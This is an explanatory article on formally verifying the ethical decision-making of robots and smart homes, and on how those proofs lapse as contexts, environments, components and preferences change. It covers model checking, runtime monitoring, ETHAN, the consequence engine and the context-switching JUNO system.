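# Verifying the ethical behaviour of autonomous systems as circumstances change

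## What changes, and why a proof about ethical behaviour can lapse

Machine ethics is the study of computer systems that have to make ethical choices, such as a robot that looks after someone at home or an uncrewed aircraft that needs a place to land in an emergency. In engineering, verification means establishing that a system meets its stated requirements. The two fields meet when a machine has rules about harm, privacy or obedience and people want evidence that it will follow them. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) identifies these people as manufacturers, users and regulators. By the mid-2010s researchers could offer them mathematical proofs about the decision-making of small robots and simulated aircraft. But a robot's proof dates from before it left the laboratory, and the robot may stay in service for years while the household, the software and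 people's wishes all change.

Plenty of machines have moral consequences without reasoning about them. The philosopher James Moor drew the relevant distinctions in 2006, and Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, restated them with everyday cases. A computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is an "ethical impact agent": it has good effects and that is all. A cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out is an "implicit ethical agent", because its designers built an ethical consideration into the mechanism. An explicit ethical agent works from general principles or rules of conduct, fits them to the situation at hand, and can find a resolution when they conflict. (Moor's fourth kind, the full ethical agent, also has consciousness and free will. Nothing below depends on whether a machine could be one.)

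An explicit ethical agent needs its ethics in a form that a program can use. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues call this the ethical encoding. It may consist of obligations and prohibitions, or of utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome is. The paper distinguishes a situation, which is one particular time, place and set of people, from a context, which is a set of situations in which the same ethical encoding applies. For example, the context "night" includes the situation in the hallway at 3 a.m. last Tuesday.

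### Proof by model checking

Engineers usually rely on testing and simulation. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, argue that neither is enough for autonomous robots, because they combine complex decision-making software with a physical presence among people. A test covers only the situations that someone thought to stage. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe formal verification as checking whether a formal description of a system satisfies a specification in formal logic. In model checking, the description is a model M that defines every possible run of the system, and a program explores all of these runs automatically. If the property φ holds in every run, this is written M ⊨ φ.

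A care robot makes this concrete. Winikoff (2019), in *Towards Deriving Verification Properties*, a working note on where such properties come from, uses a robot in the home of an elderly person. It reminds the person to eat, drink and take medication, fetches things on request, and alerts medical authorities if something goes wrong. One of its safety rules comes out as this formula:

□(leave → (follow ∨ inform))

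The square □ reads "always", the arrow reads "if … then", and ∨ reads "or". Aloud: always, if the person leaves the house, then the robot follows or informs someone. The other symbol worth knowing is the diamond ◇, "eventually". The robot's rule of obedience needs both:

□(request → ◇done)

Always, if the person requests something, then eventually the robot has done it.

A model checker either proves that every run of the model satisfies the formula or returns a counterexample, a run that breaks it. If the model allows the battery to go flat, the checker might return a run in which the robot skips a charge, the battery reaches zero, the person opens the front door, and the robot neither follows nor sends a message. An engineer reads the run, makes the robot return to its charger earlier, and checks again.

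A counterexample to the obedience rule is different because no single moment breaks the rule. For example, a person asks for a glass of water and the robot sets out, but it turns back for a more urgent task, sets out again, and repeats this forever without bringing the water. A finite model has finitely many states, so if an endless failure exists, there is one that eventually repeats in a loop, which a search of the model can find.

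### Watching the real run

All of that happens inside a model. Runtime verification works on the actual machine. From a formula of the same kind a tool generates a monitor, a component that reads the trace (the sequence of events that the running system has produced so far) and gives a verdict. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, set out the usual definition, which has three verdicts:

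- true, if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the property;
- false, if every possible continuation violates it;
- undecided, in all other cases.

The rule "never hand out the wrong medicine" is written □¬wrong, where ¬ means "not". The verdict stays undecided as long as the robot hands out the right pills, because a later one may be wrong. One wrong pill makes the verdict permanently false. So a finite trace can refute a "never" rule, but it cannot confirm one while the robot keeps running.

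"Eventually the robot calls the doctor", ◇call, is the opposite case. A single call makes it permanently true. Until then the verdict stays undecided because the call might still come, so no finite trace can refute the property. A deadline makes refutation possible, since "the robot calls the doctor within ten minutes" is false in the eleventh minute if no call has gone out. Rucco, Tesei and Merelli (2019) state more generally, in *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems*, that runtime verification can properly handle properties requiring something good to happen only if they bound the number of steps. Winikoff's rule about drinking includes a bound. Whenever more than two hours have passed since the person's last drink, the robot must either have given a reminder within the past fifteen minutes or be about to give one.

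The obedience rule is harder to monitor than either of the simple cases. After any finite trace, the robot might go on to fulfil every request or might leave one unfulfilled forever, so a monitor for □(request → ◇done) would always return "undecided". On the strict definition that most work in the field uses, a property is monitorable if every finite trace has some continuation that leads to a definite verdict. The obedience rule fails this test from the start. Ferrando and Cardoso propose "partial" monitors for properties that are hard to monitor. A partial monitor checks what it can and stops when it detects that no verdict is possible from its current state, which frees memory and computing power for other work. For a care robot, it seems better to put a deadline on the request.

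Model checking covers all runs of a model, while runtime verification checks one run of the real robot in the real house. Rucco and colleagues note that runtime verification gives weaker overall guarantees because it explores only the states that the system actually visits. Monitoring a robot through a hundred quiet evenings, for example, provides no evidence about how it will behave in its first fire. But runtime verification needs no model, and Ferrando and Cardoso recommend it for systems whose internal workings nobody can inspect. It also detects a violation only after it has happened, for example after the robot has given someone the wrong pill, and this delay matters a good deal in ethics.

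Runtime enforcement is meant to close that last gap with an enforcer, a monitor that also blocks, replaces or adds actions so that the system follows its rules. An early example is the "ethical governor" that Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes it as vetoing any lethal action that violated a prohibition or left an obligation unfulfilled.

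### Four ways for a proof to lapse

A proof of ethical behaviour combines a conditional statement with a human judgement. The conditional is that if the environment satisfies the assumptions A, then the system S has the property φ. The judgement is that having φ amounts to acceptable behaviour in contexts C. If the proof is sound, the conditional will always be true. But C, A, S and φ can each stop matching the robot in use and its circumstances, and each mismatch causes a different problem.

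A proof about ethical behaviour can lapse when the context changes. Winikoff's drinking rule, for example, has no exception for sleep. Suppose that designers prove that their robot satisfies the rule, with waking hours in mind. If the person drinks a last glass of water at ten and goes to bed, the robot will start its reminders shortly after midnight and repeat them every quarter of an hour until morning. The robot still satisfies the rule and the proof is still mathematically correct, but the ethical encoding it relies on was meant for daytime. Dennis and colleagues include this difference between day and night in a smart-home example, where the night-time encoding assigns negative utility to the residents being awake and no value to their being able to see.

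The environment can also stop matching the assumptions while the context and the rules stay the same. To derive that the person gets enough to drink, Winikoff assumes □(remind → do), meaning that whenever the robot reminds the person to do something, they do it. He considers this too strong and suggests that a logic with probabilities would be better. If the person loses their hearing or gets tired of the reminders, the assumption can fail, and the proof then no longer shows that they drink enough, even if the robot gives every reminder on time. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world, and considers the operating environment arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying robots. Even a built-in map becomes inaccurate when somebody moves the furniture.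 Moor (2007) gives an extreme example he calls the Goodman agent, a program that stores years as two digits and so treats dates from 2000 onwards as earlier than the late 1900s. Its effects were good until the end of 1999 and bad from then on, although nobody had changed the code.

The third change is to the system itself. The robot has a rule □(emergency → alerted), and the formula treats "emergency" as a plain fact. In a real robot, a learned classifier might have to decide from camera images whether the person on the floor has fallen or is doing stretching exercises. A proof about the decision rules takes the classifier's output as given. If the manufacturer retrains the classifier and the new version gets this wrong, the robot will still follow its rules correctly, but from a false premise. Arkin's governor had the same dependence, and his group called it a major assumption that the weapon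 could tell targets apart accurately. Charisi and colleagues point out that learned components are hard to certify, even when only low-level parts of a system are learned and the ethical reasoning is not. They do not discuss retraining, but it follows that evidence about the old classifier is at best indirect evidence about the new one. A changed rule set is easier to deal with, because the engineers can at least run the model checker again.

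Last, people change the rules, or change their minds. Suppose the elderly person decides that her son should stop hearing about every trip to the shops. The proof of □(leave → (follow ∨ inform)) still holds, but informing him would now breach her privacy. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that most existing approaches wrongly assume that ethical expectations are stable, uniform across people and foreseeable before deployment. They make the same criticism of work on SLEEC rules, which are social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules of the form "when X then do Y, unless Z".

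Their argument relies on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics is what law, regulation and safety requirements impose, and soft ethics is the choice that remains within those limits. For a drone that monitors wildlife, airspace regulations are hard ethics, while the acceptable amount of disturbance to the animals is soft ethics and may depend on the season, the location and the feelings of people nearby. On this view, a proof about hard ethics should stay valid longer than one about soft ethics, though laws change too.

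Charisi and colleagues saw fixed principles as an advantage, because designers can deliberate properly about them and verify the result before anyone uses the system. But this applies only where the domain is limited and its contexts are predictable, a condition that is reasonable for some industrial machines but doubtful for a home. Autili and colleagues argue from an imagined drone and report no experiment, so how quickly people's preferences change is an open question. Still, it would be rash to assume that an ageing person's preferences will stay the same over years of living with a robot.

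### Following the rules and having the right ones

After any of these changes, engineers can try to prove the property again. A successful proof verifies that the system follows its rules, but engineers need validation to check whether the rules are right. In Barry Boehm's informal definitions, which Luckcuck repeats, verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?"

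Dennis and Fisher, in the 2024 paper, use a failure of their own to challenge the popular hope that stakeholders can deal with the second question by reading and approving the encoding, making the system correct by construction. They were working on a smart home that reasoned by the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. The doctrine permits such an action only if nobody intends the bad consequences, the bad is not the means to the good, and the good outweighs the bad.

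The home had two possible actions, turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation. Its causal model was common sense:

- people can see if the lights are on or it is daylight;
- people leave if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see;
- people are safe if they leave, or if there was no danger in the first place.

The lights being on had a utility of −1, because they used electricity, and people being safe had a utility of 10. In a fire at night, the two together came to 10 − 1 = 9, so the good easily outweighed the bad. But the reasoner also tested for causes by asking whether a consequence would still hold if something else were taken away. Without the lights, nobody could see to leave, so nobody would be safe. The lights were therefore a cause of the safety. Because they had negative utility, they counted as a bad means to a good end, which the doctrine forbids, so the system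 ruled out the evacuation.

The code had no bug. A proof that the program implemented double effect correctly would have succeeded, yet the residents would have been left in a burning house because the rescue used one unit of electricity. The formalisation looked straightforward, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem, as they had. The team behind the system could not at first agree on a remedy, but has since leaned towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, which makes it a side effect of the rescue rather than a means to it. That looks right, but it fixes only one model of one house, and the team considered it only after seeing an absurd result.

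Their general proposal is to check two classes of property. The first is that the implementation always chooses the least unethical option according to its theory. The second is that the system does what people already know they want in particular scenarios, for example that the home always evacuates in a fire, day or night. The scenario property can expose the mistake because nobody derived it from the doctrine of double effect. However, somebody has to think of the scenario, and real dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, have no agreed answer to check against.

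Winikoff faces the same difficulty. His method starts from a general tenet such as "do no harm", asks how the robot could violate it, and breaks each answer down until it is precise enough to write as a formula. At every step he asks whether the list is complete. For example, he asks whether enough food, enough drink and the correct medication are sufficient for good health, and thinks one might well say no, since people also need exercise and company. A model checker cannot help with that question, because it arises before there is a formula to check.

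If the encoding adapts to its user over time, the question arises again with every update. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a system could re-verify its ethics while running, using a set of standard scenarios, and flag any user preference that appears to conflict with standard ethics. They report no implementation. This check would probably catch a home that had learned to ignore fires. It is less clear how the check should treat the woman who does not want her son informed, since it might flag her preference as a fault when tested against a standard scenario about wandering off.

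## What is proved before deployment

Most proofs about ethical reasoners concern one small component, the part that receives a list of possible actions and rejects some of them. The design goes back to the ethical governor of Arkin's group. According to the 2018 survey by Dennis and Fisher, people generally regard it as the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning. The governor sat between a weapon's planning software and its controls, and intervened only when the planner proposed lethal force. It then went through four steps:

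1. It gathered evidence about the situation and put it into logical form.
2. It compared the evidence with constraints, written as prohibitions and obligations, that represented the laws of war and the rules of engagement.
3. It vetoed any action that failed this comparison.
4. Otherwise it looked for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that was most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

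Arkin's group tested this on case studies that specified the facts in advance, including who was a legitimate target. Shim and Arkin later adapted the design to healthcare. In that version, the governor follows a conversation between a caregiver and a patient with Parkinson's disease, who may have lost control of the facial muscles. It responds to cues such as a raised voice with a remark or a gesture. The basic architecture stayed the same, but the new setting required different evidence and rules.

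A separate governor is easier to verify because engineers can examine it without the rest of the machine. But a governor that can only veto plans is of little use when the robot should intervene. For example, if someone is about to walk into a hole and the robot plans to drive past, rejecting that plan does not stop the person from falling in.

### Simulating, scoring and selecting

In 2014 Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a "consequence engine". Before the robot moves, the engine simulates every available action and scores what would happen to each person and to the robot. In the group's example, safety scores 0, a collision scores 4 and a fall into a hole scores 10. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among its safe actions as usual. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least bad for the human, so it may deliberately bump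 into someone (4) to keep them out of the hole (10).

The group tested the idea with small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for humans. When one "human" was in danger, the robot diverted it every time. When two were in danger, it rescued at least one of them in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

These results come from tests. To get a proof about the decision itself, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine in a form that a model checker could explore. Their version ranks humans ahead of robots. For each action, it adds up the severity of the outcomes it predicts for the humans, and it keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then repeats this for the robot among the remaining actions.

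Suppose, with Winfield's scores, that the robot has three options:

- staying put, after which the human falls (human 10, robot 0);
- blocking the human's path (human 4, robot 4);
- blocking the path and then rolling into the hole itself (human 4, robot 4 + 10 = 14).

The first pass removes staying put, and the second removes the third option. Staying put would keep the robot perfectly safe, but this does not affect the choice because the engine removes that action before it evaluates the robot's safety.

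The team then took the engine out of any particular setting and gave it four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄. Each action could come back from the "simulator" with any mix of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. That makes 16 possible mixes per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 cases in all. The model checker covered every combination and proved this property:

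□(selected(a₁) ∧ predicted(a₁, human in hole) → predicted(a₂, human in hole) ∧ predicted(a₃, human in hole) ∧ predicted(a₄, human in hole))

If the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave the human in the hole, it predicts the same outcome for every other action. The team proved a similar property for the robot. If the selected action puts the robot in the hole, each alternative would do the same, put the human in the hole, or involve the human in a collision.

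This proof assumes nothing about where the hole is or how people walk, so it remains valid if either changes. But every term in the formula is a prediction. If the simulator predicts that a person will stop at the edge and the person keeps walking, the engine may choose badly even though the property still holds. During operation, engineers have to monitor whether the simulator still matches the world.

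The team also ran the engine in a concrete world, a 5×5 grid with a hole in the middle, two humans, and a robot heading for a goal. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. It did prove that if a human was in danger and the robot had a safe path to them, that human did not fall.

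A probabilistic model checker then calculated that the first human never fell, while the second fell with a probability of about 72%. The robot always moved first to the same far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human. Dennis and colleagues note that choosing at random among equally good squares would have changed the outcome. An engine with verified ethical priorities can therefore still fail to save one person in most runs because of how another part of the program breaks a tie.

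They also list limits of their language. It covers only the next action, so the robot can walk into a situation where every remaining option is bad. It cannot let the robot come slightly too close to someone to avoid being destroyed, because outcomes for humans always take precedence. It also cannot represent context, so an outcome is equally bad in all circumstances. They expected this last limit to matter most in the home, where privacy competes with the duty to report problems.

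Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, applied the approach to physical robots and added a planner that proposes its own rescues. They used Asimov's three laws of robotics (do not harm humans, obey them, protect yourself) as a familiar test code, without recommending them. The model checker supplied two or three candidate tasks and tried every way in which one could be better than, worse than or equal to another under each law. This proved, for example, that the robot selects a task that breaks the third law only if every alternative breaks the first or second. They claim that the robot chooses for the right reasons, given what it believes, but not that it will always act well, because the real world is too unpredictable to prove that.

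### Ranking plans by what they violate

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes ETHAN, a system that applies ethical reasoning to whole plans for an uncrewed aircraft. In normal flight, ETHAN relies on earlier testing or verification to ensure that the aircraft behaves acceptably. It uses ethical reasoning only in emergencies, when a planner has to propose new, unverified plans. Each plan comes with a list of the ethical principles it would violate.

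An ethical principle here is a logical formula φ. The agent treats making φ false, or allowing it to become false, as unethical. A policy is a finite set of these principles, ordered by how serious it is to violate them. In one emergency-landing study, harming people was the most serious violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

To compare two plans, ETHAN sets aside the violations they share. The plan whose most serious remaining violation ranks higher is worse, and if these rank equally, the plan with more violations is worse. A plan with no violations is better than any plan that has some. Dennis gives the example of an aircraft in trouble on a runway in the lecture slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics*. The aircraft can turn left and damage itself and airport equipment, turn right and damage itself and perhaps hit people, or continue and perhaps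 hit a manned aircraft. Both turns damage the aircraft, so ETHAN sets that damage aside. Turning right is then worse, because endangering people ranks higher than damaging equipment. Continuing also puts people at risk, so the aircraft turns left.

The model checker proved that if ETHAN selects a plan that violates a principle, it does so only because the other available plans are worse (or, where two plans tie, just as bad). Dennis describes three ways of varying the inputs:

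- The plans were anonymous, and the checker tried every combination of violations.
- The plans and their consequences were fixed, and the checker varied which plans were available.
- The plans and consequences were fixed, and the checker varied whether each plan succeeded when the aircraft tried it.

In the landing study, the options were an empty field, an empty public road, a field with overhead power lines and a field with people in it. The checks confirmed that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. But the property guarantees only the least unethical of the available options, so it still holds when the aircraft lands in the field with people because there is no other option.

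ETHAN relies on an external agent to supply a ranking that suits the context, and as Dennis and colleagues pointed out in 2021, the system came with no account of how this happens. So the verification covers changes in the available plans, in what they violate and in whether they work, but not a change in the ranking. Suppose the power line supplies a hospital. Ranking property last was sensible over farmland, but now damage to property may kill patients. If the external agent keeps sending the farmland ranking, ETHAN will follow it and the proof will not reveal the problem. *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal to apply ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, accurately says that the agent selects the most ethical plan "according to a specified policy". Later work includes the change of policy in the model by using encodings that switch with the context.

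### The smart home in numbers

Anyone can read and approve a short ordering of four principles. The effects of utilities are harder to foresee, though utilities look just as easy to approve. Dennis's slides give more numbers for the smart home that left its residents in a fire rather than switch on the lights. The lights being on is worth −1, people leaving the house −1 and people being safe 10. People being able to see is worth 0 or 2, depending on the context. Under the familiar causal rules, people get out in a fire at night only if the lights are on and the home attempts an evacuation. The slides summarise double effect as two tests. The consequences must be positive on balance, and nobody may intend a negative consequence.

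The slides do not include the sums, but these are easy to work out for a fire at night:

| Option | What follows | Total if seeing is worth 0 | Total if seeing is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nobody leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Lights only | Lights on, people can see | −1 | +1 |
| Evacuation only | Nobody can see, so nobody leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Both | Lights on, people see, leave and are safe | 8 | 10 |

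Suppose the reasoner judges one action at a time by the balance. If seeing is worth 0, switching on the lights comes to −1, so the lights stay off. Attempting an evacuation in the dark moves nobody and comes to 0, which is not positive, so the home does nothing. If seeing is worth 2, switching on the lights comes to +1, so the home does it. An evacuation then adds −1 + 10 = 9, and people get out. Whether they survive therefore depends on a difference of two units in the value of seeing, even though their safety is worth 10 in both cases.

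If the reasoner treats lights and evacuation as a single option, the total is 8 even when seeing is worth 0, and the balance does not block that option. So the result also depends on how the program groups actions, which a list of utilities would not show. A value of 0 for seeing is reasonable at night, when people are asleep and do not need to see, but it becomes dangerous if there is a fire.

Raising the value of seeing would not fix the version that Dennis and Fisher published in 2024. Its reasoner also bans bad means to good ends, which is why it blocked the evacuation. If seeing were worth 2, switching on the lights would be a bad means to seeing as well, so the home could not switch them on even on an ordinary evening.

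The simplified model in their paper appears to have further problems. It lists the lights being on as an intended consequence of switching them on, but the reasoner allows no intended consequence with negative utility. The reasoner also requires at least one intended consequence with positive utility, and the model assigns no utility to the only other one it lists, that people leave the house. If a missing utility counts as zero, the home would not evacuate people even in daylight. The team now leans towards treating electricity use as a side effect, which would remove the objections to the lights but still leave the model without an intended consequence of positive utility. The full model may well avoid this problem, which is easy to miss even in a model of a few lines.

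Stakeholders could reasonably approve each of these numbers, since electricity costs a little, leaving home at night is a nuisance, and safety matters far more than either. But approving each number is not the same as approving the home's behaviour, which depends on how the reasoner combines them. It would be more useful to show people what the home does in a fire and ask them to approve that.

### Checking the reasoner and checking the rules

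In 2024, Dennis and Fisher proposed two categories of property, correct implementation of the ethical theory and correct choice of rules. The proof about the hole and ETHAN's proof over anonymous plans concern implementation. The landing study and the smart home's duty to evacuate concern the choice of rules, where the checker works with concrete options and people have decided beforehand what should happen.

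ETHAN's proof over anonymous plans still holds when a new plan arrives, because the checker has already tried every combination of violations that a plan could have. But the landing study assumes that the road is empty. If traffic returns, landing there endangers people as well as property, and engineers have to correct the scenario and run the check again. Dennis's slides also list "sanity checking" properties, such as legal constraints and overriding safety concerns. These seem the best candidates for a permanent set of checks, as they should hold whatever ethical theory or utilities the system uses.

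A solver can also find a set of rules consistent without showing that a useful system could follow them. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) formalises rules on consent, withdrawal and data use for systems that draw on people's financial data. An automated solver confirmed that the rules were compatible, but the example it produced was a system that collected and used no data and had nobody withdrawing from it, so it broke no rule about data.

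The researchers therefore added a violating scenario for each property, such as data collection without valid consent, and in every case the solver found the scenario impossible under the rules. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a scenario that contradicts a rule will always be impossible under that rule. The evacuation scenario could reveal a mistake because it came from outside the theory.

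*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) extends both kinds of check to rules with degrees of truth. In its case study, a care robot offers medicine to a competent adult who refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. It rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10, then converts the ratings into overlapping "fuzzy" categories. Severity can be "high" to degree 0.9, for example. The robot then uses rules to derive the risk of physical harm and choose an action. It calculates a conclusion's degree of truth by multiplying the lowest degree of truth among the rule's conditions by the rule's certainty factor.

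Verification converts the rules into a Petri net, a graph in which tokens move from conditions to conclusions, and searches it for four structural faults: missing rules, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundancy. None were reported in the case study. Validation compares the model with a "referent", a second model that domain experts write independently of the first. This comparison showed that the robot's model left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, which the experts had included, and a rule that depended on them.

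After adding both, Dyoub and Lisi ran two numerical tests. In the first, high severity at 0.9 and a bad mental condition at 0.8 gave "high risk" a degree of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, above the experts' threshold of 0.70. In the second, for a moderately ill patient in good mental condition, the experts wanted "try again later" to exceed 0.70, but the model reached only 0.64. Dyoub and Lisi conclude that the model still contains errors.

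However, the fault may lie in the referent. The revised model uses the experts' own certainty factors, 0.80 for each of the two rules involved. By the paper's formula, the second factor should apply too, which lowers the result to 0.51. Even if every input were fully true, the chain could reach only 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, so the experts' model would fail its own test. An independent standard adds to the two categories, but it is another ethical encoding and needs checking as much as the first. Dyoub and Lisi had so far implemented only the module that calculates risk, so the complete robot decision-maker was still only a design.

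## Switching ethical encodings by context and checking every combination

ETHAN relied on an external agent to supply a ranking that suited the circumstances, so its proofs did not cover a change of ranking. In 2021, Dennis and colleagues moved this step into the ethical system. Their agent works out which contexts it is in, adjusts its ethical encoding to match, and then chooses an action. Because the adjustment is part of the program, a model checker can explore it too. The case study is a smart home that can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the house.

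### Guards, updates and the default model

Dennis and colleagues define an ethical reasoner as a function. It takes a description of the situation, an ethical encoding and a set of actions, and returns the actions that it recommends or allows:

ER(situation, encoding, available actions) = acceptable actions

They deliberately leave the form of the encoding open.

A context specification is a pair ⟨φ, f⟩. The guard formula φ is true exactly when the context holds, and the update function f turns an encoding into the version for that context.

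In the paper's simplest example, the encoding assigns utilities to two conditions. Having the lights off is always worth 1, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 by day and in the evening, and 0 at night. Every ten minutes the home checks whether a light is on, and switches it off if the total utility of doing so is positive. In the evening, the total would be 1 − 10 = −9, so the light stays on. At night it is 1 + 0 = 1, so the light goes off. The light also goes off by day, despite the encoding being the same as in the evening, because the home can infer that daylight keeps visibility good.

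Replacing the whole encoding is practical when it has only two numbers. The team's implementation, JUNO, uses updates that list only the differences from a default model. JUNO is built around HERA, the Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent, a software library that can evaluate the same action by several ethical theories. A context in JUNO can do four things:

- change the utility of a consequence;
- change whether an action or consequence is good or bad for someone;
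- add a goal for the system;
- add a fact about the situation.

Updates can overwrite utilities and effects, but they can only add goals and facts, not remove them. JUNO therefore always discards the current model, copies the default model and applies the update of every context that holds now. Suppose the "day" context adds the fact that people can see. If JUNO applied later updates on top of the daytime model, that fact would remain after sunset, and the home would leave the lights off. Since updates can't remove goals or facts from the default model either, it must contain only those that are right in every context.

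When several contexts hold at once, the order of the updates could affect the result. Dennis and colleagues prevent this with a consistency condition. If two guards can be true together, and their updates both set the same utility or the same effect on a person, they must set it to the same value.

For example, suppose the context "night" sets the value of being able to see to 0, and a designer adds a context "night and awake" that sets it to 10, for people who get up for a glass of water. Whenever "night and awake" is true, "night" is also true, so both contexts apply at once and break the condition. The designer has to narrow "night" to "night and nobody awake". This is easy with two contexts, but in a large system each new context may require changes to the guards of old ones.

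Goals and facts need no such condition, because adding them in any order produces the same set. But that set may still make little sense. One context could add the goal of keeping the residents asleep while another adds the goal of getting them out of the house, and the condition would accept both.

### The six phases

JUNO repeats a cycle of six phases:

1. **Perceive.** JUNO reads its sensors, adds what they report to its beliefs, and deletes earlier sensor beliefs that no longer hold. A belief is just an entry in the list of statements that the program treats as true.
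2. **Infer.** It applies rules that add further beliefs. These can include an obligation to do something later.
3. **Update the model.** It returns to the default model and applies the update of every context whose guard follows from its beliefs.
4. **Judge permissibility.** HERA works out which actions are ethically acceptable, and JUNO selects one. If there are none, JUNO selects "do nothing".
5. **Act.** JUNO attempts the selected action.
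6. **Clean up.** It removes beliefs that the action has made obsolete, such as an obligation it has just carried out.

Between the update and the judgement, JUNO must also work out which goals each action serves. HERA originally left this to the user, but the team found that users could not easily do it. In JUNO, the user lists goals for the whole system, and a consequence counts as a goal of an action if it is on that list and would not have occurred without the action. Safety is a goal of evacuating a burning house, but not of evacuating on an ordinary evening, when the residents would have been safe anyway. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of actions and consequences, so a model twice as large may take eight times as long.

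Because of this cycle, JUNO performs only actions that HERA has found permissible, with one exception. When every other action has failed the ethical test, JUNO falls back on "do nothing" without testing it, even though inaction may be the worst choice in an emergency.

### Working out the lights

The team's fuller lighting example has a default model that assigns a utility of 50 to the residents' safety, 10 to being able to see and −1 to using electricity. The "day" context adds the fact that people can see. The "night" context reduces the utility of seeing to 0, assigns −1 to being awake and marks being awake as bad for the residents. Neither context holds in the evening, so the default model applies unchanged.

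HERA's utilitarian test adds up the utilities of all of an option's consequences and permits the option only if no other has a higher total. If there is no danger, safety adds 50 whatever the home does, so the sums below leave it out.

| Time | Lights on | Lights off | The home chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 | Off |
| Evening | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 | On |
| Night | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | Off |

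The home behaves differently in the evening than during the day because it is dark, although the utilities are the same. Its behaviour changes again at night, when it is still dark but a utility has changed. A context can therefore change the home's behaviour through either the facts or the utilities, and an engineer who looks only at the list of utilities would miss the changes caused by facts.

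### The games console

Besides the utilitarian test, the team tried one based on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, had turned this into a test that a program can apply. JUNO's version works like this:

- An action treats someone as an end if one of its goals is good for them. (Lindner and Bentzen also require that none of its goals is bad for them.)
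- An action treats someone as a means if it affects them, for good or ill, through a step that is needed to reach the goal.
- The test permits an action if everyone whom the action treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end.

This test can forbid an action that makes everyone happy. In Lindner and Bentzen's example, Bob gives Alice flowers to make Celia happy, because Celia will enjoy seeing how thrilled Alice is. Alice's happiness serves Bob's goal but is not itself a goal of his, so he is using her merely as a means. If he also wants Alice to be happy, the test permits the gift.

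The same reasoning applies to the games console. The children are noisy, and a parent wants to watch television. If the home turns on the console, the children enjoy playing and become quiet, so the parent can watch. The utilitarian agent turns it on because this increases total utility. The Kantian agent does not, because the children's playing would be a means to let the parent watch television, and the children gain nothing from that goal.

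If the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents instead, both agents turn on the console. The children are still a means to a quiet house, but they benefit from the presents, so the action also treats them as an end.

An earlier version of the example, in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018), makes different assumptions, including that video games are bad for the child. The home can turn on the game, with or without reminding the mother about the presents, or do nothing. The utilitarian choice is to turn on the game without reminding her, because she will then watch her favourite show, which has a higher utility than wrapping. The Kantian choice is to turn on the game and remind her. The doctrine of double effect requires the home to do nothing, because both other options use something bad to obtain something good.

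By 2021 the children benefited from playing. This reversal doesn't affect whether the Kantian test counts them as a means, because good and bad effects both count. The verdict depends on whether the parent's goal is good for the children. Dennis and colleagues assume that wrapping presents is good for them and watching television is not, but admit that this is arguable. A parent who is much kinder after an hour's rest might well say that the television benefits the children too. If the encoding included this benefit, the Kantian agent would turn on the console. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) criticises Lindner and Bentzen's test for this reliance on an informal and subjective notion of what affects a person.

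Contexts can also combine in ways that change the Kantian result. Suppose one parent wants to watch television while the other wraps presents. Both contexts hold, so JUNO adds both goals. Because the goal of wrapping presents is good for the children, turning on the console now treats them as an end and passes the test.

A more serious limit of the Kantian test is that it can only rule actions out. On an evening when the children are quiet, it permits both turning on the lights and evacuating the house, and does not rank them. The team therefore had the utilitarian reasoner choose among the permitted actions. Lindner and Bentzen had found a similar problem in the case of a man who lets a woman drown. Their basic test permits this because he is not using her for anything, so they had to add a principle favouring actions whose goals benefit the most people.

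### Every sequence of contexts

Dennis and colleagues expected users to change their home's ethical encoding, for example because their attitude to screen time had changed. Trial and error may be good enough for controlling lights, but not for responding to fires, so the team wanted proof that the home would respond properly to a fire in every context, including after a user changed the encoding.

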